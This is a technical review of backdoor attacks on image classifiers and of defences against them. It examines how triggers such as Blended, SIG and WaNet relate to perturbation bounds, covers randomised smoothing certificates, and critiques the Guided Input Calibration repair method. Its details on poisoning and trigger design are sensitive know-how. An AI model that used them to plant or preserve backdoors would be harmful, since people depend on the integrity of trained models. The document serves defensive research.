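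Whether the Blended trigger fits within the L∞ bound depends on the blend ratio, which varies between papers. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) and *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* set it to 0.1, and at that ratio the trigger always fits. *BaDExpert* and *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) use 0.2, and the trigger then fits only if no value in the picture differs from the pattern by more than 0.5, which is rare in a photograph.

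An L∞ bound of 0.1, or 25.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, allows one strength of SIG and excludes another within the same experiment. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni and colleagues poisoned training pictures of traffic signs with a wave of strength 20, which is within the bound, then used 30 or more in the attack itself, which exceeds it. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* uses a strength of 40 on CIFAR-10, which exceeds both bounds in the table.

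For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran scale the random movements of their control points to an average of 0.5 in each direction. If the units are pixels, the largest movement is about one pixel. Shifting a black and white edge by half a pixel changes a pixel value by 0.5, so an L∞ bound of 0.1 excludes the warp on most photographs.

Limits designed for warps are much less likely to exclude Nguyen and Tran's trigger, because its movements are small and vary smoothly between control points about ten pixels apart. Nguyen and Tran wanted a warp that was small, smooth and contained within the picture's border, and a defender would probably want the same of a helpful warp. Restricting the form of g works better. A six-parameter affine warp cannot reproduce a random 4 by 4 grid of movements, which has 32 parameters. Nguyen and Tran avoided affine triggers because ordinary changes of viewpoint can produce the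 same effect in clean photographs.

The form of g matters less for Blended, even though the trigger changes each picture differently and a universal perturbation cannot reproduce it exactly. With pattern k and a ratio of 0.1, adding 0.1 × (k − 0.5) to every picture comes within 0.05 of the trigger's change at every value.

A smaller δ would exclude more triggers, but it would also prevent more repairs. The low-contrast camera already needs changes of up to 0.25. A limit that excludes a full-strength trigger may also still allow a weaker version that sometimes works. In their tests on handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp from dark to bright instead of a wave. The target class was the digit 7, 30 per cent of its training images were poisoned, and the trigger had a strength of 30 in training. ASR was 49 per cent at a test strength of 30, 61 at 40, 77 at 60 and 87 at 80. Because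 ASR rose gradually, a weakened trigger might still work on some pictures, but these tests included no strength below the one used in training.

Training could produce any trigger within the allowed set, but it may not find it. The set has 3,072 dimensions, and the trigger may occupy a very small part of it. WaNet's trigger, for example, is a narrow target. After training with disturbed warps, Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 93.55 per cent of pictures with a disturbed version of the trigger. Whether a backdoored model's gradients lead towards its trigger is a separate question.

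Wei and colleagues argue that δ stops g from producing patterns "resembling trigger patterns with significant modifications". This argument works for high-contrast patches but not for Blended at a ratio of 0.1 or SIG at a strength of 20, where any protection must come from training dynamics.

### When the prediction cannot change

A bound can guarantee something about the frozen model's prediction without any assumption about how g was trained. The argument has three steps, with all distances in the same norm:

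1. The model f predicts the same class for every picture within a distance r of x.
2. The transformed picture g(x) is at most δ from x, and δ is smaller than r.
3. Therefore f predicts the same class for g(x) as for x.

This holds even if an attacker chose g. The transformation therefore cannot make a correct prediction wrong or fix a wrong one.

The toy model from the first section, whose prediction changes where the two pixels are equal, illustrates both cases. The stop sign at (0.6, 0.4), which the model gets wrong, is an L2 distance of 0.141 from that line. The clear stop sign at (0.35, 0.65), which the model gets right, is 0.212 away. With a δ of 0.1, no transformation can change either prediction. With a δ of 0.18, a transformation can correct the first prediction but cannot change the second. With a δ of 0.25, it could correct the first or make the second wrong.

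A useful δ exists in this example only because the misclassified picture is closer to the line than the correctly classified one. A stop sign at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.566 away on the wrong side, and any δ large enough to correct it could also cause the model to misclassify the clear sign. Triggered pictures may well resemble this distant stop sign, because the attacker has trained the model to put them in the target class with high confidence.

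The guarantee covers only the predicted class, not the features, the probabilities or the content of the picture. If x already belongs to the target class, g could add the complete trigger without changing the prediction. SIG's poisoned training pictures are target-class pictures with the trigger added, so an unchanged prediction does not make a picture safe to use in a repair. The value of r also applies only to the model's current weights, which a repair changes.

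### Randomised smoothing

For a two-class linear model, a simple formula gives r as the distance to the line between the classes. Large neural networks have no such formula. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. For larger networks, r usually comes from *randomised smoothing*. Earlier researchers had proposed this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a sharper guarantee for it.

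The method replaces f with a smoothed classifier S. To classify x, the software makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. S(x) is the class that f predicts most often. If the probability of that class is p_A and the probability of the runner-up is p_B, then S predicts the same class everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

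Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With two classes, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f predicts the same class for 90 per cent of the noisy copies, R is 0.64. At 99 per cent, R is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that give class A a probability of at least p_A around x, the one most easily changed by a movement of length d has a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. After the movement, it still predicts class A with a probability of

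Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because for any longer movement some classifier with those probabilities would change its prediction.

In practice, the software has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius that was too large. Each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. The share of ImageNet test pictures with both a correct prediction and a certificate fell quickly as the required radius grew:

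| Certified L2 radius | Correct and certified (%) | Correct without a certificate requirement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

These radii are much smaller than the largest changes that an L∞ bound of 0.1 allows. To guarantee that no such change alters a prediction, R would have to exceed 5.54 on a 32 by 32 image and 38.8 on a 224 by 224 image. Even if f predicted the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies, R would be only about 4σ, so reaching 5.54 would take a σ of about 1.4, more than the range from black to white.

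Smoothing is also hard to apply to a frozen model. The guarantee applies to S, so the user must run the model on many noisy copies of each input. An ordinary model has not learned to classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. The owner of a suspect model may be unable to do this without clean reference data. Gaussian noise also certifies only L2 distances, which are a poor measure of warps. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

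The theorem does not require the prediction to be correct or the model to be free of backdoors. If f predicts the target class for 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a triggered picture, the theorem certifies the target class. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this property to measure an attack's strength as the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the attacker's answer.

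Noise may drown out a trigger, but not every faint trigger is easy to drown out. The SIG wave of strength 20 changes each value by at most 0.078, far less than noise with a σ of 0.5. But its L2 norm is 3.07, about six times σ, so a detector that combines evidence from all the pixels would rarely miss it. Finding out whether a particular backdoored network can do this requires testing it.

The two kinds of certificate limit each other's radius. Suppose the classifier S labels a clean image correctly but assigns its triggered version to the target class, and let d be the L2 distance between the two images. The certified regions around them cannot overlap, because S would have to assign two classes to any image in both regions. The two radii therefore add up to at most d.

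For a trigger that turns one black pixel white, d is 1.73. If the triggered picture has a certified radius of 1.16, the clean picture's radius is at most 0.57. A transformation with an L2 bound of 0.5 cannot correct the triggered picture, although it may also be unable to cause an error on the clean one. With a bound of 1.73, it can remove the white pixel, but it can also add one, because both changes are the same size.

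## Guided Input Calibration, which adjusts outside data for backdoor removal

Repairing a backdoored model with auxiliary data unlike its original training data can make it much less accurate. Wei and colleagues measured this loss in February 2025 and proposed Guided Input Calibration (GIC) to reduce it. Before the repair, GIC uses gradients from the suspect model to learn a small perturbation for each auxiliary image.

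### Repair methods and their need for clean data

Wei and colleagues tested seven repair methods. The summaries below draw on *Publications*, Wei's web page of abstracts from earlier papers, and on *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | How it repairs the model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT) | Continues ordinary training on the auxiliary data |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes with an optimiser chosen to shrink the weights of neurons linked to the backdoor |
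| FST | Fine-tunes while moving the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values |
| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's attention patterns |
| SAU | Creates adversarial pictures that fool both the backdoored and the repaired model, then trains the model to resist them |
| ANP | Removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances |
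| NPD | Inserts one learned linear layer to filter out the trigger's features |

Clean pictures can be hard to get. *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to privacy concerns and a shortage of data. A defender who holds the poisoned training set could try to pick out its clean pictures, but *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example can be enough to defeat a leading detector of poisoned data. The remaining option is to use pictures from another source.

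### Five sources of auxiliary data

For each of three datasets, Wei and colleagues used 95 per cent of the training pictures to build a poisoned training set and trained a *victim*, their name for the backdoored model, on it. By default the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the pictures and chose the first class as the target. The auxiliary set was always 5 per cent of the size of the original training set, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. It came from one of five sources:

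- *Seen* pictures are clean pictures from the victim's own training set. The researchers knew which pictures they had poisoned, so they could choose perfectly. A real defender could not.
- *Reserved* pictures are the 5 per cent that they kept out of training.
- *Brightened* pictures have a change of brightness that the victim never met in training.
- *Synthetic* pictures come from image generators.
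- *External* pictures, used only with CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size.

Seen pictures preserved clean accuracy best with every repair method, but they did not always remove the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the Blended trigger, probably because the victim already classifies its own training pictures almost perfectly, so their loss is near zero and fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar pictures help by moving the weights away from their backdoored values. This effect was inconsistent, and where repair with seen pictures already worked well, unfamiliar ones sometimes made the ASR more variable.

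External pictures also damaged the model's ordinary performance. In the tests against BadNets, using them instead of reserved pictures lowered the ACC after fine-tuning from 88.72 to 76.42 per cent. With NPD, the ACC fell only from 87.85 to 84.33 per cent. NPD learns only one added layer, and unsuitable data can do more harm when a repair can change more of the model.

Some of the accuracy lost in a repair has nothing to do with the backdoor or the source of the data. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) audited BackdoorBench, the testing platform that Wei and colleagues used, by running the same repairs on a near-identical "twin" of each victim model. Each twin was trained with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant a working backdoor. In the BadNets tests, seven of the eight repairs lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). The eighth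 ruined the twin. The loss also depended on the amount of clean data. Pruning and then fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1 per cent of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

Mismatched data also hurts defences that purify the inputs instead of the weights. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes such a defence for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Training the defence's internal models on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, lowered clean accuracy by 5.31 per cent on average over 11 attacks and raised ASR by 1.14 per cent. ASR rose most for Blended, SIG and a low-frequency trigger, all of which spread over the whole image.

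### The calibration step

GIC starts from n auxiliary pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ. It looks for the transformation g that minimises

Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), subject to ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ δ for every i,

where f is the frozen victim, L is the classification loss and p says which norm measures the change. This is the ordinary labelled training objective, with a suspect model as f. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues used g(x) = x + ε, with a separate ε for each picture and an L∞ bound of 0.1. The procedure has five steps:

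1. Set every value of ε to zero.
2. Run x + ε through the frozen victim and compute the loss against the label y.
3. Pass the gradient back to ε and update ε with the optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, keeping every value within the bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ε has had 100 updates, then store x + ε with the label y.
5. Unfreeze the model and run an existing repair method on the stored pictures.

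Once the repair is finished, the defender discards the perturbations, and the repaired model receives ordinary pictures.

For CIFAR-10, calibration learns 2,500 × 3,072 = 7.68 million numbers. It needs 250,000 forward and backward passes, the same number as five rounds of training on all 50,000 training pictures.

Adam's learning rate makes the first update unusually large. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first update, after a standard correction for starting at zero, each average contains only the current gradient q. The update for each pixel value is therefore

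−0.1 × q / √(q²),

which is −0.1 if q is positive and +0.1 if q is negative. Only gradients close to zero, around 10⁻⁸ or smaller, give a noticeably smaller update, because Adam adds a constant of about that size to the denominator. A single update thus takes nearly every pixel value to the edge of the allowed range. It is the same move as a one-step adversarial attack based on the gradient's sign, but in the opposite direction.

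On the toy stop sign, the first update reaches the bound, at (0.5, 0.5). The gradient still points the same way there, so the other 99 updates leave the values unchanged. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, and later updates can move some values back from the bound. The bound, rather than the learning rate, keeps the change small. On a scale of 0 to 1, it allows a change about three times as large as the 8/255 that Croce and colleagues allowed their attackers.

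### What the defender must already have

Unlike test-time methods that rely on entropy or pseudo-labels, GIC needs labels, because y appears in its loss. This adds to the requirements of the repair methods. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that repairs typically need labelled data or special training procedures, which makes them hard to use outside supervised learning. Calibration also makes wrong labels harder to catch. If a cat is labelled as a dog, GIC alters the image so that the victim model is more likely to classify it as a dog, which removes the high loss that might have exposed the mistake.

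The method also assumes that the auxiliary pictures contain no triggers. Calibration does not remove triggers. With a bound of 0.1, it cannot restore the dark background under a white patch.

Even pictures that nobody has tampered with may not meet this condition. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the labels of training pictures. The attacker finds a pattern that occurs naturally in many of the pictures and relabels ones that contain it. The pattern becomes the trigger, and genuine pictures from elsewhere can contain it too. When Lee and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the backdoored one on clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time. They did not test GIC, but their attack shows that confirming a picture is authentic does not establish that it is free of triggers.

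### Results against BadNets

Wei and colleagues published results for six of the seven repairs against BadNets on CIFAR-10. This table gives them for external pictures, in per cent:

| Repair | ACC without GIC | ACC with GIC | ASR without GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 82.74 | 86.48 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPD | 84.33 | 86.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| FT | 76.42 | 85.06 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| FT-SAM | 79.66 | 86.99 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
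| FST | 77.55 | 84.35 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| SAU | 79.87 | 83.98 | 0.78 | 1.22 |

Calibration raised ACC with every repair method. The gain was largest for fine-tuning, which had lost the most ACC when external pictures replaced reserved ones, and calibration recovered 8.64 of those 12.30 points. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, one BadNets victim with the same type of network had an ACC of 91.32 per cent before any repair. If the victim here was similar, fine-tuning on external pictures lowered ACC by about 15 points without calibration and about 6 with it.

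The gains were smaller where the data already suited the model. These are the averages over the same six repairs:

| Auxiliary data | ACC without GIC | ACC with GIC | ASR without GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.2 | 88.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Brightened | 87.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Synthetic | 87.2 | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| External | 80.1 | 85.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

ACC rose in all 24 combinations of repair method and data source. ASR rose in 15 and fell in 9, and the direction depended mainly on the repair method. For all four data sources, ASR fell with fine-tuning and rose with FT-SAM, FST and SAU.

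These ASR figures are too low to be good evidence about the backdoor, because a model's ordinary mistakes also put some pictures in the target class by chance. If a ten-class model has an ACC of 87 per cent and spreads its mistakes evenly, it puts about 13/9, or 1.4 per cent, of the pictures from other classes in the target class. After calibration, FT-SAM left an ASR of 1.31 per cent, which is no more than a model without a backdoor might show. The fall in ASR with fine-tuning could also come from fewer ordinary mistakes. The published tables have no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

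### Harder triggers and harder datasets

The next table shows results for FT-SAM with external pictures against six attacks. Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each picture, and LF uses a low-frequency trigger.

| Attack | ACC without GIC | ACC with GIC | ASR without GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.66 | 86.99 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| Blended | 80.45 | 88.71 | 10.07 | 10.47 |
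| Input-Aware | 85.13 | 90.54 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| SIG | 80.87 | 85.13 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| LF | 82.36 | 89.77 | 3.32 | 3.53 |
| WaNet | 83.64 | 89.72 | 1.60 | 1.79 |

Blended is the most informative case because part of the backdoor survived. The model still assigned about one triggered picture in ten to the target class, well above the 1 or 2 per cent that ordinary mistakes would explain. Calibration added 8.26 points of ACC and left the ASR almost unchanged. On average, then, it did not help remove the rest of the backdoor or noticeably strengthen it, even though low-ratio Blended and some versions of SIG fit within an L∞ bound of 0.1. ASR rose slightly for five of the six triggers.

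ACC figures for different attacks are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench's default settings for WaNet and Input-Aware never reduce the learning rate during training, which leaves those victim models less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning can then raise their accuracy, so the repair appears not to reduce it. Results with and without GIC can still be compared, provided that both repairs started from the same victim model.

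Wei and colleagues also combined FT-SAM with synthetic pictures on two other datasets. On German traffic signs, calibration raised ACC from 90.08 to 96.62 per cent for BadNets, from 88.41 to 92.02 for Blended and from 93.42 to 96.04 for Input-Aware. ASR stayed below 1.4 per cent throughout.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, synthetic pictures performed very poorly without calibration. ACC after the repair was 15.39 per cent for BadNets, 18.56 for Blended and 22.02 for Input-Aware. GIC raised it to 39.62, 43.06 and 45.02 per cent, the largest gains in the paper, but a repaired model that misclassifies more than half of all clean pictures is still a poor result. The low ASR, 0.04 to 1.95 per cent, is also less informative here, because a model that has lost most of its ability to do the task may have lost its response to the trigger as well.

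Average accuracy can hide further damage. Song and colleagues describe a repair to a model trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 that cut ASR to 0.05 per cent and raised overall ACC by 0.72 points, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points. They also cite two groups who found that backdoors can return after a repair has brought the ASR close to zero. The published GIC results do not include accuracy by class or attempts to revive the backdoor.

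### Better data or a gentler repair?

Wei and colleagues attribute the gain in ACC to calibration making the auxiliary pictures resemble the original training data. Another explanation is that the repair changes the model less when the pictures are calibrated. In fine-tuning, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. If calibration raises p from 0.6 to 0.99, the size of that gradient falls from 0.4 to 0.01. The picture then changes the weights far less, at least at the start, so the model keeps more of what it had learned, possibly including the backdoor.

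Wei and colleagues themselves acknowledge that unfamiliar data helps to remove a backdoor, and that making the data more familiar reduces this benefit and may raise the ASR. The ASR increases with FT-SAM, FST and SAU are consistent with this explanation, although they are small.

One could separate the two explanations by repairing the model on uncalibrated pictures with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, so that its ACC matches that of the model repaired with GIC. If its ASR were still higher than with GIC, that would mean calibration does more than weaken the repair. The published tables include neither this comparison nor one with random perturbations of the same size.

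The paper's t-SNE plots don't settle the question either. t-SNE draws high-dimensional features as points on a flat map, mostly preserving which points are neighbours. The external pictures lie apart from the seen ones before calibration and close to them afterwards. But GIC trains each picture to score highly for its label, so the picture's features should move towards those of that class even if it doesn't come to resemble a training photograph. The seen pictures are also all clean, so closeness to them does not rule out closeness to triggered ones.

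### The theorem and its proof

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a model with two classes. The model turns a picture into a feature vector φ and gives the correct class the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−W·φ)),

where W·φ is the dot product of the features with the final layer's weights. No feature vector is longer than M. The theorem compares a calibrated picture, with features a, to a training picture that receives the same probability p, with features b. It states that

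‖a − b‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) × [ln((1 − p)/p)]².

The proof takes four steps:

1. Equal probabilities mean equal scores, so W·a = W·b = s, where s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding the two gives W·(a + b) = 2s.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. So ‖W‖ × ‖a + b‖ is at least 2|s|, and ‖a + b‖² is at least 4s²/‖W‖².
3. The parallelogram law says that ‖a − b‖² + ‖a + b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². Since neither vector is longer than M, the right-hand side is at most 4M².
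4. Subtracting the smallest possible value of ‖a + b‖² leaves ‖a − b‖² ≤ 4M² − 4s²/‖W‖². This is the theorem, because ln((1 − p)/p) is −s and squaring removes the sign.

The same argument covers more than two classes when p is at least one half and the final layer has no bias terms. W then stands for the difference between the final-layer weights of the correct class and those of any other class.

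For M = 10 and ‖W‖ = 1, the limit on the distance is as follows:

| Probability p | Score s | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 17.8 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 7.8 |

Two vectors of length 10 cannot be more than 20 apart, so the first row contains no information. At 99 per cent confidence, the theorem rules out only the top 11 per cent of that range. The theorem becomes informative only when the score approaches its maximum of M × ‖W‖, which is 10 here.

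The reason is geometric. All possible feature vectors lie in a ball of radius M. Those with score s lie on a flat slice through the ball, and the theorem's limit is the diameter of that slice. The slice is almost as wide as the ball near the centre and shrinks to a point at the edge.

The proof does not require the matched training picture to be clean, because it uses only the picture's probability and the length of its feature vector. The victim's training set included triggered pictures with the target label, and the victim learned to give those high confidence too.

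Suppose there are two features and W = (1, 0), so only the first affects the score. A clean picture of the target class might have features (4.6, 8.88), and a triggered picture (4.6, −8.88). Both feature vectors have a length of 10 and give a probability of 0.99, but they lie at opposite ends of the slice. A calibrated picture could land exactly on the triggered one and still satisfy the theorem when compared with either. Raising the probability to 0.9999 would bring all three pictures within 7.8 of one another, but the theorem would still give no reason to expect the calibrated picture to be nearer the clean one. This matters for auxiliary pictures with the target label, because the trigger would lower the loss only for them.

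The theorem also assumes that a matching training picture exists. Wei and colleagues argue that the model is most confident about its training pictures, so a confident calibrated picture must resemble one of them. But optimised inputs can produce high confidence without resembling any training picture. The Anti-Adversary layer, for instance, raises confidence to nearly 100 per cent on almost every picture it receives. If calibration makes the victim model more confident than it is on any training picture, there is no matching picture and the theorem's assumption fails.

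### The missing appendix and later work

The most relevant experiment would check whether calibrated pictures have picked up features of the trigger. Wei and colleagues say they ran this test and found no characteristics of poisoned data in the pictures, even for attacks that change pictures only slightly. They refer to an appendix for the evidence, but the preprint doesn't contain one. Readers therefore cannot tell which attacks they tested, what they measured or whether they examined pictures with the target label separately.

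*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial examples made for a backdoored model behave much like its triggered pictures. GIC also follows the backdoored model's gradients, but it moves each picture towards its given label instead of away from it. To test whether the resulting perturbations act like the trigger, one could add those learned for target-class pictures to clean pictures of other classes and count how many the backdoored model then puts in the target class. Perturbations can shift the predictions of sound models too, so the test would also need equally large perturbations learned on a model without a backdoor for comparison.

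GIC does not appear to have been published in a peer-reviewed venue or independently replicated by October 2026. *Shaokui Wei*, a bibliography page for the first author, lists the paper only as a preprint from February 2025. Song and colleagues still cited the preprint in September 2026, for the finding that the source of the auxiliary data affects a repair. That finding rests on broader evidence than the claims about calibration.

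Wei and colleagues list two limitations of GIC. It still needs auxiliary data somewhat related to the original task, and they tested it mainly on models that do not keep learning after deployment. They left the choice of bound, learning rate and transformation type for later study.

Newer repair methods may reduce the need for outside data. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes one that can work with less than 0.1 per cent of the clean data, which for CIFAR-10 would be under 50 pictures. A defender who can collect and check that many suitable pictures by hand may not need calibration.

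## Why the model's own loss does not separate triggers from ordinary features

GIC and prompt training both use the suspect model's loss to evaluate every change to a picture. For a picture with the target label, a backdoored model's loss is low if the object is clear or if the trigger is present. Training may therefore add trigger-like patterns, suppress them or leave them unchanged. The outcome depends mostly on the label in the loss and on how the model responds to a weak version of the trigger.

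### A backdoor with one target class

Let p be the probability the model assigns to the target class. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1 if the picture has the target label, and p if it has any other label. Gradient descent therefore raises the score for pictures with the target label and lowers it for the rest. It does so by changing whichever pixels affect the score, and in a backdoored model these can include the trigger's pixels.

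In a toy model with invented numbers, s is the amount of object evidence in a picture and t is the amount of trigger evidence, with t = 1 for a complete trigger. The target class scores 2s + 6t, and the only other class always scores 1. A clear object (s = 1, t = 0) gives the target class a score of 2, while a complete trigger on a picture of the other class (s = 0, t = 1) gives it 6. A picture with s = 3 and no trigger would also give the target class 6. Because the loss depends only on these scores, it would be exactly the same for that picture as for the triggered one.

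Suppose an auxiliary picture has the target label but little object evidence (s = 0.4, t = 0). The model gives the target class a probability of 0.45. The gradient of the score is (2, 6), and the steepest step of a given L2 length follows that direction. The share of its squared length that goes to t is

6² / (2² + 6²) = 36/40 = 90 per cent.

A step of length 0.5 adds 0.16 to s and 0.47 to t, almost half a trigger, and raises the probability to 0.95. A step of the same length along s alone would raise it only to 0.69.

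Under an L∞ bound, s and t can each rise by the same amount δ. The score then rises by 2δ + 6δ, so 75 per cent of the gain comes from t. The bound keeps t from rising further than s, but in a real picture the trigger is a pattern spread over many pixels, and a small change to each pixel can add up to a complete trigger, as with Blended at a ratio of 0.1.

The table shows how the loss in the toy model changes with t. A negative slope means that training adds trigger evidence.

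| Picture | Label in the loss | Probability of target class | Slope of the loss in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, target class (s = 0.4, t = 0) | Target | 0.450 | −3.30 |
| Clean, other class (s = 0, t = 0) | Other | 0.269 | +1.61 |
| Triggered, other class (s = 0, t = 1) | Target, from the model's own prediction | 0.993 | −0.04 |
| Triggered, other class (s = 0, t = 1) | Other, from a person who knows the answer | 0.993 | +5.96 |

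Clean pictures with the target label are most at risk in GIC. These pictures make up about 250 of its 2,500 auxiliary pictures for CIFAR-10 if the ten classes are equally common. In pictures with other labels, training suppresses anything that resembles the trigger. This suppression is weak if the model already gives the target class a probability near zero, as it does for most pictures it classifies well.

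A triggered test picture has no label, so a test-time method has to use the model's own prediction, which is the target class. The slope of the loss is about 80 times smaller than for the clean target-class picture, and following it still adds trigger evidence. Even minimising the loss exactly would keep the wrong prediction, for the same reason as with the Anti-Adversary layer. The hard likelihood ratio of Mummadi and colleagues keeps a large gradient here, but it also points towards the target class.

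Only the true label produces a strong push against the trigger, and neither GIC nor a test-time method has triggered pictures with true labels.

### Shared and separate perturbations

The risk is lower if all pictures share one perturbation. Suppose a small change raises the target class's score equally in every picture. Averaging the slopes p − 1 and p over the dataset gives the slope of the average loss:

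average probability of the target class − share of pictures with the target label.

If 10 per cent of the pictures have the target label and the model gives the target class an average probability of 6 per cent, the slope is −0.04 and training adds the change. Once the average probability passes 10 per cent, the slope becomes positive and training stops adding the change. A full trigger would put nearly every picture in the target class, which would greatly increase the loss. A universal perturbation trained on correctly labelled pictures from many classes is therefore unlikely to become a full trigger.

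GIC's separate perturbations have no such restraint. Each target-class picture can acquire trigger evidence without raising the loss on any other picture.

The toy model also makes the strong assumption that the score rises in proportion to t. If t had no effect on the score until t passed 0.8, the slope at t = 0 would be zero, and small steps from a clean picture would change only s. The disturbed warps in WaNet's training push the model towards this kind of threshold. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real gradients lead towards the trigger.

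### Backdoors that shift every class

An *all-to-all* backdoor has no single target class. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, by Mu, Niu and colleagues, tests a version in which the trigger makes the model label each picture as the next class in the list. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the model labels a triggered cat as a deer and a triggered deer as a dog.

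When the model recognises a deer, the trigger raises the score for "dog" and therefore the loss, so training suppresses it. But if the model mistakes the deer for a cat, the trigger may raise the score for "deer", which is the correct label, so training may add the trigger. The risk now lies in pictures of any class that the model mistakes for the class before it, rather than in a single class. Such mistakes are more common when the auxiliary data differ from the training data.

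Mu and colleagues' five all-to-all models assigned the attacker's label to 84 to 94 per cent of triggered test pictures. Such a model must still recognise a cat to label it "deer", so its features probably retain the original class, but a confidence loss has no term that would recover that class.

### What the gradients of backdoored models contain

Mu and colleagues ran an adversarial attack that did not aim for any particular wrong class on models with and without backdoors. In a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, the altered pictures spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11 per cent in each. In models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40 per cent went to the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had chosen. The target class was also the most common prediction in tests with Blended and SIG backdoors, traffic signs and all-to-all backdoors.

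The WaNet result is especially informative because the gradients still led towards the target class far more often than chance, even though training included disturbed warps.

To test whether the altered pictures resembled triggered ones, the researchers compared the features of both just before the final layer. The table gives the average L2 distance from the triggered pictures' features.

| Attack | Adversarial pictures made on a clean model | Adversarial pictures made on the backdoored model |
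|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 |
| Blended | 124.22 | 75.09 |
| Input-Aware | 40.42 | 28.66 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 |

The distances fell by 29 to 67 per cent. Mu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of picture activate the same neurons. However, pictures that a model puts in the same class tend to have similar features at this depth anyway. Comparing the altered pictures with clean pictures of the target class would help show whether the altered ones share the trigger's features or only those of the target class.

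Mu and colleagues also give a theorem for a linear model with K classes and a trigger P that the attacker adds to the picture. It assumes that the model classifies the clean training pictures perfectly with a large margin τ. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P is its component in the direction of P, then

|r_P| / |r| ≥ aℓ|P|² / √[a²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + b)²],

where a = √2 − 1, b = √2K/(e^τ + K) and ℓ is a positive constant from the analysis.

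The bound is largest when b approaches zero, which happens as the margin grows. The terms in ℓ|P|² then cancel, leaving a/√(a² + 1), or 0.38. At best, therefore, the theorem guarantees that 38 per cent of the perturbation's length, or 15 per cent of its squared length, lies along the trigger. Mu and colleagues describe the perturbation as very similar to the trigger, which is more than the theorem guarantees. Still, 38 per cent is much more than a random direction among 3,072 pixel values would typically have along any given pattern, which is about 2 per cent of its length.

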